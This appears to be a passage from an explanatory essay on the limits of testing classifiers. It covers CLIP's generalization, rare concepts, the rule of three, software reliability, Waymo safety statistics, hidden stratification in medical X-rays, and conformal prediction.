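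Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They first confirmed that similarity matters. CLIP correctly classified 69 percent of test sketches that had near-duplicates in the training data, but only 35 percent of those with no similar counterpart. They then removed the roughly 8.3 million training images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. An ImageNet-trained network that did equally well on photographs would be expected to classify about 14 percent of the sketches correctly, given the usual relation between accuracy on photographs and on sketches.

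Close copies of the test images therefore explain little of CLIP's success. But millions of other drawings stayed in the training data. The experiment removed sketches of dogs that looked like the test sketches of dogs, but left the sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say it is still an open question whether CLIP can combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize a sketch of a dog.

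In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, removed almost everything but photographs from CLIP's training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, drawings or unclear cases, and used most of them to train a classifier to sort other images. They used this classifier to help assemble 57 million images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on these alone. They then compared this model with versions trained on the same number of images of other sorts. The table gives average accuracy on cleaned test sets.

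| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without drawings in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings and none on photographs. A test set of photographs would not have shown this loss. Adding more photographs didn't reduce the relative loss, which was about the same for training sets between 4 million and 57 million images. The true loss may be a little larger, because the sorting of drawings from photographs was about 98 percent precise and some drawings probably remained in the training data.

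Still, 17.8 percent is far better than guessing among so many categories, so some of what CLIP learned from photographs carries over. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model that starts with more photographs needs far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. The two experiments suggest that, to do well, a network needs training images in the same style as the test images, but not close matches to each one. This counts against the strictest version of the combinatorial argument, that a dataset must contain every combination. It supports a weaker version, that a dataset needs a fair number of examples of each important factor. But neither experiment directly tested new combinations, and both trained a fairly small version of CLIP.

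Even the web has very few examples of some things. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, appeared in five web datasets, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. For CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold. If accuracy improves by some amount between 100 and 1,000 examples, the same improvement again takes another 9,000 examples, and the next takes another 90,000. The pattern persisted when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

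More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in every dataset, although the datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million images and their makers had filtered them differently. Gathering more data from the web therefore tends to add more of what is already common. This is an obstacle to coverage even if tiny changes of camera angle don't count as new kinds.

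Udandarao and colleagues then built a test set from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not be the only reason, since a wormsnake is also easy to confuse with other snakes. Larger models did relatively better. Among them, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. So the gap may keep shrinking as models improve, even if datasets still contain few examples of many concepts.

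### Testing chosen hazards and searching for the worst case

If no dataset covers every case, a tester can search for the difficult cases rather than wait for them to appear. Yuille and Liu propose searching for the worst cases and compare this to the way engineers test aeroplanes by identifying their weak points.

The method works best when people already know what causes failures. Stereo vision programs estimate distance by finding the same point in the images from two cameras. Shiny or textureless surfaces make this matching difficult, and researchers call such conditions hazard factors. With computer graphics, a tester can make a surface shinier step by step while keeping everything else the same, and see when the program fails. The sofa experiment varied viewpoint in the same way. For the road-sign classifier, a tester could render each sign with a tenth of its surface under snow, then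 two tenths, and so on.

The method assumes that there are only a few hazard factors. Three factors with ten settings each give 1,000 combinations, which a computer can easily render and test. Thirteen such factors give 10¹³ combinations, which is too many to test. If a tester assumes that failures never depend on more than two factors at once, 169 well-chosen images are enough, because they can include every pair of settings among the thirteen factors. But she will probably miss a failure that occurs only when snow, low sun and a tilted sign are combined.

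It also assumes that somebody can name the factors. Yuille and Liu concede in the Gradient version that this will be very hard for most visual tasks. They therefore suggest a broader search that changes an image in more complex ways, such as hiding parts of an object or altering its material, as long as a person would still recognize it. In his slides, Yuille calls such tests "Adversarial Examiners". The test set changes as the examiner probes an algorithm for weaknesses. Such a search can find hazards that nobody thought of, but if it finds none, the classifier may be sound or the search may have been poor.

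Rendered images must also resemble real ones closely enough for the failures to carry over, and Yuille and Liu acknowledge that many vision researchers doubt this. An unrestricted search will almost always find a failure, since attackers can fool networks even with changes too small to see. A sign buried completely in snow is not a fair test, because nobody could read it. So the tester has to decide beforehand which images are fair, for example those with snow over at most a third of the sign, and this is again a judgement about which variation is relevant.

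Finally, a search for failures doesn't show how often they occur, because the cases it finds are not random draws. The sofa detector's low scores on sofas seen from above would matter a lot for a camera mounted near the ceiling and very little for a robot vacuum cleaner. A developer still has to find out how often such cases arise in use to know how much the weakness adds to R(f).

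## Rare failures and the number of tests needed to exclude them

Unlike a deliberate search for failures, a random test shows how often a classifier goes wrong, but it can miss very rare failures. Suppose none of the road-sign classifier's 100 errors on 10,000 images was dangerous. It sometimes confused a limit of 50 with a limit of 60, for instance, but never read a stop sign as a speed limit. The developer would like to conclude that it practically never makes dangerous errors, and simple arithmetic shows how far the test supports that conclusion.

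### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the classifier makes a dangerous error on the next case. If the test cases are independent random draws, n of them contain no dangerous error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If p were above 3/n, the chance of a test without failures would be less than 5 percent.

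For the road-sign classifier, 10,000 images exclude only rates of dangerous error above 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a car that reads 1,000 signs a day would make a dangerous error about every three days. A manufacturer with a million such cars needs a far lower rate, because together they read a billion signs a day. Even a rate of one in a billion would mean about one dangerous error a day. To exclude rates above one in a billion, the developer needs about 3 billion test images without a dangerous error. If one occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and she needs about 4.7 billion images.

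The limit depends only on n, so it would hold even if the missing mass were zero and the test set contained every kind of sign.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to life-critical software, such as the programs that control an aircraft in flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took as their example a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy of such a program would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years.

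Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A road-sign classifier partly qualifies, because a computer can classify stored images much faster than a car passes signs. But testers must also check whether each answer is right. If a person needs ten seconds to check an image, checking 3 billion images takes about 4,200 working years. A second program could check the answers, but it would miss any mistakes it shares with the classifier.

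Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of running several versions of a program and letting them vote. If three versions each err on one input in a million, and do so independently, two or more will err together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions shared far more errors than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

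If two road-sign classifiers each err on 1 percent of images and their errors are independent, both will err on the same image 0.01 percent of the time. But suppose that each gets half of the snow-covered signs wrong, and that these make up 50 of every 10,000 images. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, both will err on about 0.13 percent of images, 13 times as many.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't avoid the need for lengthy testing either. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which programmers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each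 later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A developer who retrains her classifier after a dangerous error may change its answers for many other images, so strictly she has to restart her count of failure-free tests from zero.

### What prior evidence can add

A developer usually knows more than her test results, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out how much this knowledge can help. In a Bayesian analysis, the tester starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which expresses her prior belief, and updates it on the test results. If she starts with a flat distribution and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability that the program survives another t hours is

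t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The same reasoning applies to images as a close approximation. After 10,000 images without a dangerous error, there is an even chance of another 10,000 without one, but only about a 1 percent chance of another million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior distribution is rather unrealistic, so they ask what prior belief would justify a strong claim after a short test. Suppose a tester has run a program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants at least even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, she must have put the probability at 46 percent before the test, and the test raises it to 50 percent. Almost all of her confidence comes from the prior belief, so she needs good evidence for it.

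One source of such evidence is the record of the development method. If a method has met its reliability target in all n earlier projects, a tester who began with no opinion about it should put the probability of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of missing the target. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones and that someone confirmed that those succeeded. Mathematical proofs can also help, but they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and nobody has a formal description of everything a stop sign can look like in a photograph. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence justifies somewhat more confidence, but not nearly enough to claim a failure rate of one in a billion.

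Their argument concerns what people can know about a product's reliability before it goes into use. Some products are very reliable. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers could confirm this only by observing many switches in use.

The most practical response that Littlewood and Strigini discuss is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power stations, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free tests are enough to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A carmaker could likewise combine the road-sign classifier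 with a map of known stop signs, since snow doesn't affect the map. The map helps most if its errors occur in different places from the classifier's.

### What driverless mileage can now settle

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars kill at no more than this rate, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless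 cars injure people at no more than the human rate.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026.

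The company compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. It counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows approximate crash counts calculated from the company's published percentages.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
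|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the upper end of a 95 percent interval around Waymo's 3 crashes is about 9, far below 58. A study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the result for injuries. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The researchers judged for themselves which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

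Waymo's death rate is harder to establish. The 95 percent reduction is not an estimate for deaths alone, because Waymo's serious-injury category combines deaths with injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time. Showing that a fleet beats the national rate takes 275 million miles if there are no deaths, about 435 million if there is one, and about 580 million if there are two. Waymo added about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it could pass 435 million in 2027. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, which Waymo would need another 42 years to reach at the same pace. The national rate is only a rough standard for comparison, since it includes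 freeways, trucks and motorcycles.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection from critics, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads, and for that purpose the average is the right standard. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a new car with good emergency braking would need a different comparison.

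Even the firm results hold only for conditions like those in the data. Waymo notes that its cities have no significant snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human one covers snow. The record also concerns a whole car with several kinds of sensor, and may combine several versions of the software. It gives strong reason to expect fewer injuries from this fleet on similar streets, but doesn't show how often any one classifier in the car misreads a sign.

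### Weighting errors by their cost

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that the problem is counting all errors equally, and that the developer should choose a loss function that penalizes dangerous errors much more. A low R(f) would then mean low expected harm, which is much closer to what a user wants to know.

This reply repairs the definition, but it makes R(f) much harder to estimate. Suppose an ordinary error costs 1 and a dangerous error costs 10,000. The road-sign classifier makes an ordinary error on 1 percent of cases and a dangerous one on 1 case in 100,000. Its true risk is

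R(f) = 0.01 · 1 + 0.00001 · 10,000 = 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11

Dangerous errors are a thousandth as common as ordinary ones, yet they account for more than nine-tenths of the risk. A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the risk estimate is about 0.01, one-eleventh of the true value of 0.11. If the test set contains exactly one, the estimate is about 1.01, roughly nine times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but no single test of this size can give a value close to 0.11.

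The standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.32, nearly three times the risk, whereas that of the plain error rate was only a tenth of its value. To estimate the cost-weighted risk with the same relative precision, the developer would need about 8.3 million random images instead of 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality helps even less, because the number of examples it requires for a given margin grows with B², where B is the largest possible loss. Compared with a largest loss of 1, that multiplies the number required here by 100 million.

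The risk also depends on the loss the developer chooses to assign to a dangerous error. Setting it at 20,000 instead of 10,000 nearly doubles the risk, although the classifier hasn't changed.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

If the developer knows where dangerous errors are likely to occur, she can include more of those cases in the test and correct for this afterwards. The correction weights the result for each kind of case by how often that kind occurs in use:

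R(f) = w₁ · R₁ + w₂ · R₂ + … + wₖ · Rₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of cases that belong to kind i, and Rᵢ is the average loss on that kind. The developer can estimate each Rᵢ from as many examples as she likes, because the weights restore the true proportions.

Suppose all dangerous errors occur on stop signs partly hidden by a branch or a parked van. Such signs make up 1 in 1,000 cases, and the classifier makes a dangerous error on 1 percent of them. A random test set of 10,000 images would contain only about ten of these signs. The developer instead tests 5,000 images of partly hidden stop signs and 5,000 images of everything else. She can expect about 50 dangerous errors on the partly hidden signs, enough to estimate the error rate on these signs as 1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. After weighting, her estimate of R(f) is 0.11 with a standard deviation of about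 0.014. A random test would need about 5 million images to be as precise.

To get this precision, she has to find 5,000 independent images of partly hidden stop signs. That might mean searching through 5 million ordinary images, although a map of stop signs would shorten the search. She also needs to know what share of the images a car sees on the road contain such signs. If she assumes 1 in 1,000 and the true share is 1 in 500, her estimate of the danger will be half the true value, however many images she tests. Rendering can produce the test images with less effort, but she would still need to find out how common such signs are on the road.

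A more serious limit is that she can oversample only the dangers someone has thought of. Suppose the classifier also misreads every stop sign with a certain sticker, and such signs are 1 case in 100,000. These errors add 0.1 to the risk, making the true value 0.21. The 5,000 ordinary images have only about a 5 percent chance of including a sign with the sticker, about half the chance she would have had if she hadn't given half of the test to hidden signs. If they don't include one, she reports a risk of 0.11 with a small standard deviation, and she can't tell from her results that the true risk is almost twice as high.

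She has to go back to the rule of three for dangers nobody has thought of. If she finds no dangerous errors in 5,000 ordinary images, she can rule out only rates above 6 in 10,000. If each such error counts as a loss of 10,000, unknown dangers could add as much as 6 to her estimated risk of 0.11.

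## Error within groups and on single cases

Some weaknesses show up in the test results but barely affect the average error. The road-sign classifier misread 25 of the 50 snow-covered signs, an error rate of 50 percent, but these mistakes add only a quarter of a percentage point to its test error. With so few images the estimate is rough (the 95 percent interval runs from about 37 to 63 percent), but even 37 percent is far above the overall error of 1 percent. If the classifier had misread all 50, its test error would have been 1.25 percent, and a developer who looked only at the total might not have noticed the problem.

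### From the overall error to a single case

While R(f) covers all cases, the group error for a group G is the probability of a mistake given that the case belongs to G:

P( f(x) ≠ y | x belongs to G )

A group that makes up a share w of all cases contributes w times its group error to R(f). This contribution can't be larger than R(f) itself, so

group error ≤ R(f) / w

If the overall error is 1 percent, a group that makes up half of all cases has an error of at most 2 percent, and a group that makes up a tenth has an error of at most 10 percent. A group that makes up less than 1 percent of cases could have any error rate, even 100 percent. Snow-covered signs make up 0.5 percent of cases. To be sure from the overall error alone that the classifier misreads at most 1 percent of them, the developer would have to show that the overall error is at most 0.005 percent, or one mistake in 20,000.

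A driver wants to know whether the classifier has read this particular sign correctly. If the image is clear enough for everyone to agree on its label, the classifier is either right or wrong about it, and would give the same answer if it saw the same image again. An error rate such as 1 percent or 50 percent therefore has to come from a group of images that includes this one. The rate depends on which group is chosen, and whether it justifies a belief about the single image is a further question.

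### Rare categories and misleading accuracy

Groups of cases sorted by the classifier's answer can have very different error rates when one category is rare. Suppose 2 percent of the people who take a medical test have the disease. A program that always answers "healthy" is right 98 percent of the time but detects none of the people who have it.

Now take a useful test that detects 95 percent of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of healthy people (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, 200 are ill, and the test detects 190 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 490 of the 9,800 healthy people. Of the 680 positive results, only 190 are correct, or about 28 percent. In general, if p is the share of people who are ill,

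share of positive results that are correct = (sensitivity · p) / (sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p))

Only about one in 900 negative results from the same test is wrong. The overall error of 5 percent doesn't match the error rate among people who test positive or among those who test negative, and it is higher than the error of the program that always answers "healthy".

*Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a real classifier with the same problem. It detects pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Its specificity was 97 percent, yet if 1 percent of patients had the condition, only 12.5 percent of its alarms would be correct. That may be good enough for its intended use, which was to put urgent X-rays at the front of the queue overnight, since a radiologist would look at only about eight flagged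 X-rays for each real case.

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because a program that always answers "healthy" scores only 50 percent on it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, a study of intensive care X-rays, language models that accept images as well as text scored exactly 50 percent on pneumothorax, no better than a program that ignores the image. Experienced doctors averaged 77 percent on good-quality images and 99 percent on poor ones, an odd order that probably reflects how few of the patients had a pneumothorax.

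### Hidden groups in medical images

A developer can compute the error on snowy signs because she can see the snow and count the signs. Other groups go unnoticed because nobody has labelled them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification and look for it in several collections of X-rays.

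Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax. They used a network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the X-ray showed a drain.

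The measure of performance was the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80 percent of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on them. A drain means that doctors have already treated the patient, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

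The share of correct alarms was also lower without drains, at 60 percent instead of 90. Part of that difference could come from base rates, because pneumothorax without a drain was the rarer kind in this collection. But the AUC doesn't depend on how common a condition is, so base rates can't explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.77.

In a second example, a network detected 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1 percent of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. By these figures, about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were through the neck of the bone, though such fractures made up only an eighth of the total.

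Newer networks show the same weakness on pneumothorax. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained networks on 4,758 chest X-rays and separately examined the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. With only a simple final layer trained for the task, two of the networks detected about 96 percent of these small cases when a chest tube was present. On the 138 small cases without a tube, none of the eight did better than guessing. Further training raised one network to 72 percent. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six models did worse on images without chest tubes, and the sixth was close to guessing on pneumothorax in any case.

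But hidden weak groups aren't inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) report an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and good results in several clinically important groups, which they credit to comprehensive training. So a developer has to check her own classifier for hidden weak groups rather than infer them from the earlier failures.

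Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find groups on which a classifier does badly. An expert can list the important groups in advance and label the test set by group, but will miss any group that nobody thought of. A person can search the mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may fail to notice one, especially if the group is rare. An algorithm can cluster images that the network represents similarly, and a person can then inspect the clusters with the most errors. Clustering worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17 percent of the pneumothoraces in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone X-rays, the clusters hardly differed in the features of interest.

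Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried the clustering approach on a larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a network to detect enlarged hearts using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images, it was 87 percent accurate but detected only 47 percent of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15 percent of the patients had the condition, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been about 85 percent accurate.

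The network's accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 percent across groups of test images divided by recorded facts such as sex, age and the direction of the X-ray beam. Across 15 clusters found by an algorithm, accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent, and the share of enlarged hearts detected ranged from 10 to 98 percent. The network missed about nine out of ten enlarged hearts in one of the worst clusters, which consisted largely of men with a high body mass index.

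The clusters exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the algorithm used the network's outputs to form them. In a cluster of images that the network mostly classified as positive, it will detect most enlarged hearts and raise many false alarms. Still, Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of images and measured the errors on another, so the large differences can't just be chance patterns in the images used for clustering. They could not describe every cluster in words, which makes it harder for a hospital to know which patients need extra care.

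Regulators have reason to ask for results by group, because large groups can dominate any measure that covers the whole test set, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns. But Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States that found fewer than 19 percent had published results by age group, and fewer than 4 percent gave information on race or ethnicity.

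### Which group a case belongs to

Even if a patient had the error rate for every group, she wouldn't know which one applied to her. The table gives the heart network's error rate in several groups from Bissoto and colleagues' test, with the half-width of each 95 percent interval.

| Group | Test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 22,281 | 13% ± 1 |
| Women | 9,127 | 13% ± 1 |
| Patients over 60 | 12,229 | 16% ± 1 |
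| Black patients | 1,164 | 17% ± 2 |
| Patients with severe obesity | 711 | 19% ± 3 |
| Patients with oedema (excess fluid) | 5,454 | 20% ± 1 |
| X-ray beam entering from the back | 2,960 | 11% ± 1 |

One woman could belong to every group in the table, and the error rates that apply to her range from 11 to 20 percent. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use the reference class problem. How the groups rank also depends on the kind of error. The network had a higher error rate on Black patients than on patients overall, but it detected 60 percent of the enlarged hearts among Black patients, compared with 47 percent overall.

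A natural answer is to use the error in the narrowest group, the patients who share all of her relevant features. The developer has to measure that error directly, because the group errors in the table don't determine it. It could be lower than 11 percent or higher than 20. But the number of test images per group falls quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 test images provide about ten per combination on average, and many combinations may have none. Suppose 5 of the 50 snowy road signs were photographed at night and the classifier misread 3 of those 5. The error for snowy signs at night is 60 percent, with an interval from about 15 to 95 percent.

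Sourget and colleagues had this problem with Asian patients and with patients aged 18 to 25. Their models often scored much better or much worse on Asian patients than on others, but so few Asian patients had each disease that chance could explain the difference.

Another way to choose the group is by similarity to the case itself. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, compare each new input with the training examples within a set distance of it. If those examples all have the label that the classifier gives, their program reports "I know". If their labels conflict, it reports "I may know", and if there are no examples within that distance, "I don't know". If the developer sets the distance very small, the program finds no neighbours and always reports "I don't know". If the distance is very large, the neighbours include examples of every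 category, and the program always reports "I may know". The best distance lies in between and can differ from one part of the input space to another.

A tester who searches for groups with high error can find them for any classifier that makes mistakes. For example, she could group the 100 images that the road-sign classifier got wrong, and the group error would be 100 percent. She therefore has to define each group without using the correct labels of the images on which she measures its error. If she searches through many groups, some may also have high error by chance, just as some classifiers may score well by chance when many are tested on one test set, so she should check the worst groups on fresh images.

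### Sets of labels that contain the right one at a stated rate

A classifier can also express doubt about a single case by giving several labels. Conformal prediction is a method for turning any classifier's scores into sets of labels that contain the correct one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 95 percent. In a version that Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes, she could proceed like this:

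1. She trains the classifier on some of her examples and sets aside 999 others for calibration.
2. For each calibration image, she computes a score for how badly the correct label fits. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that label.
3. She sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as her threshold. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. For a new image, she keeps every label with a score no higher than the threshold. Here, that means every label to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.1.

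If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.98, the set contains only "stop". If it sees a snowy sign and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a limit of 50 and 0.4 to a limit of 60, the set contains both limits, and the car can slow down until it has a better view.

The guarantee holds because all the images are random draws, so the score of the new image's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score is in the top 50, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. With n calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

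The argument works for any classifier and any distribution of cases. A poor classifier's sets still contain the correct label 95 percent of the time, but they are larger and therefore less useful. The 5 percent error rate is an average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can give a somewhat higher rate. A formula of Vovk's implies that a developer with 999 calibration images can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most a little over 6 percent.

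But the guarantee also averages over inputs, like R(f). Vovk points out that a method with a 5 percent error rate may err on 10 percent of men and no women, and that both groups could object to the 5 percent figure. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for older patients to keep the overall error rate on target. Only 0.5 percent of road signs are covered in snow, so the developer's sets could leave out the correct label for every snow-covered sign and still meet their target.

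### Why no method can guarantee the rate for every input

Ideally, the set for each image x would contain the correct label with a probability of at least 95 percent given that very image:

P( y is in the set | x ) ≥ 0.95 for almost every x and every distribution P

Vovk proved that a method can meet this requirement only by producing uninformative prediction sets, and he credits the main idea to earlier work by Lei and Wasserman. For any input that has zero probability of recurring exactly, each possible label, however implausible, must appear in the set at least 95 percent of the time. With 40 categories of road sign, the average set would contain at least 38 labels.

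Suppose a method leaves "stop" out of the set for a certain image of a speed limit sign more than 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical to ours except that all images within a tiny distance of this one show stop signs. If the distance is small enough, a sample from either world will almost certainly contain no image from that region, so the method receives the same data in both worlds and leaves out "stop" equally often. This breaks the guarantee in the second world, where "stop" is the correct label. To keep the guarantee, the method must therefore include "stop" for this image at least 95 percent of the time in our world too. The same argument applies to every other label.

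The second world is bizarre, since a tiny change to a clear photograph of a speed limit sign doesn't normally turn it into a photograph of a stop sign. A developer can rule out such worlds by assuming that similar images usually have the same label. Under such assumptions, some statistical methods approach the right rate for each input as the data grow. But this guarantee depends on the assumption being true, which the data can't fully confirm.

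The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists two other situations in which a developer can give a guarantee for a single input. Either she knows the true distribution, which she never does for photographs, or the exact input recurs. A medical form with three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible inputs, so a hospital could collect many examples of each and give a guarantee for every one. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but it is so large that a developer will practically never see the same one twice.

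Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could give a weaker guarantee, a 95 percent rate within every group that makes up at least a given share of cases. The inequality for group errors provides one solution. If the sets miss the correct label in at most 0.5 percent of all cases, they miss it in at most 5 percent of any group that makes up a tenth of cases. For groups as small as the snowy signs, the overall miss rate has to be at most 0.025 percent, which requires very large sets. Barber and colleagues proved, for predictions of a number such as blood pressure, that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution if it has to guarantee the rate for every possible group. But these groups include absurd ones, whose patients have nothing in common except that the method fails on them.

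### Guarantees for chosen groups and what they cost

A developer can get useful guarantees for groups she names in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists group guarantees among the ways researchers have "partially bypassed" the impossibility result. In Vovk's version, she calibrates each group separately, for example using only snowy images to set the threshold for snowy signs. The counting argument then applies within each group.

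The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration data. For a 95 percent rate, each group needs at least 19 images, because with fewer the set has to include every label. With exactly 19, the threshold is the worst score among them, so a single odd image can make the sets very large. If one sign in 200 is snowy, she needs about 3,800 random images to collect 19 snowy ones, and about 200,000 to collect 999. She can save effort by looking for snowy signs deliberately, as long as those she finds are typical of the snowy signs that cars meet.

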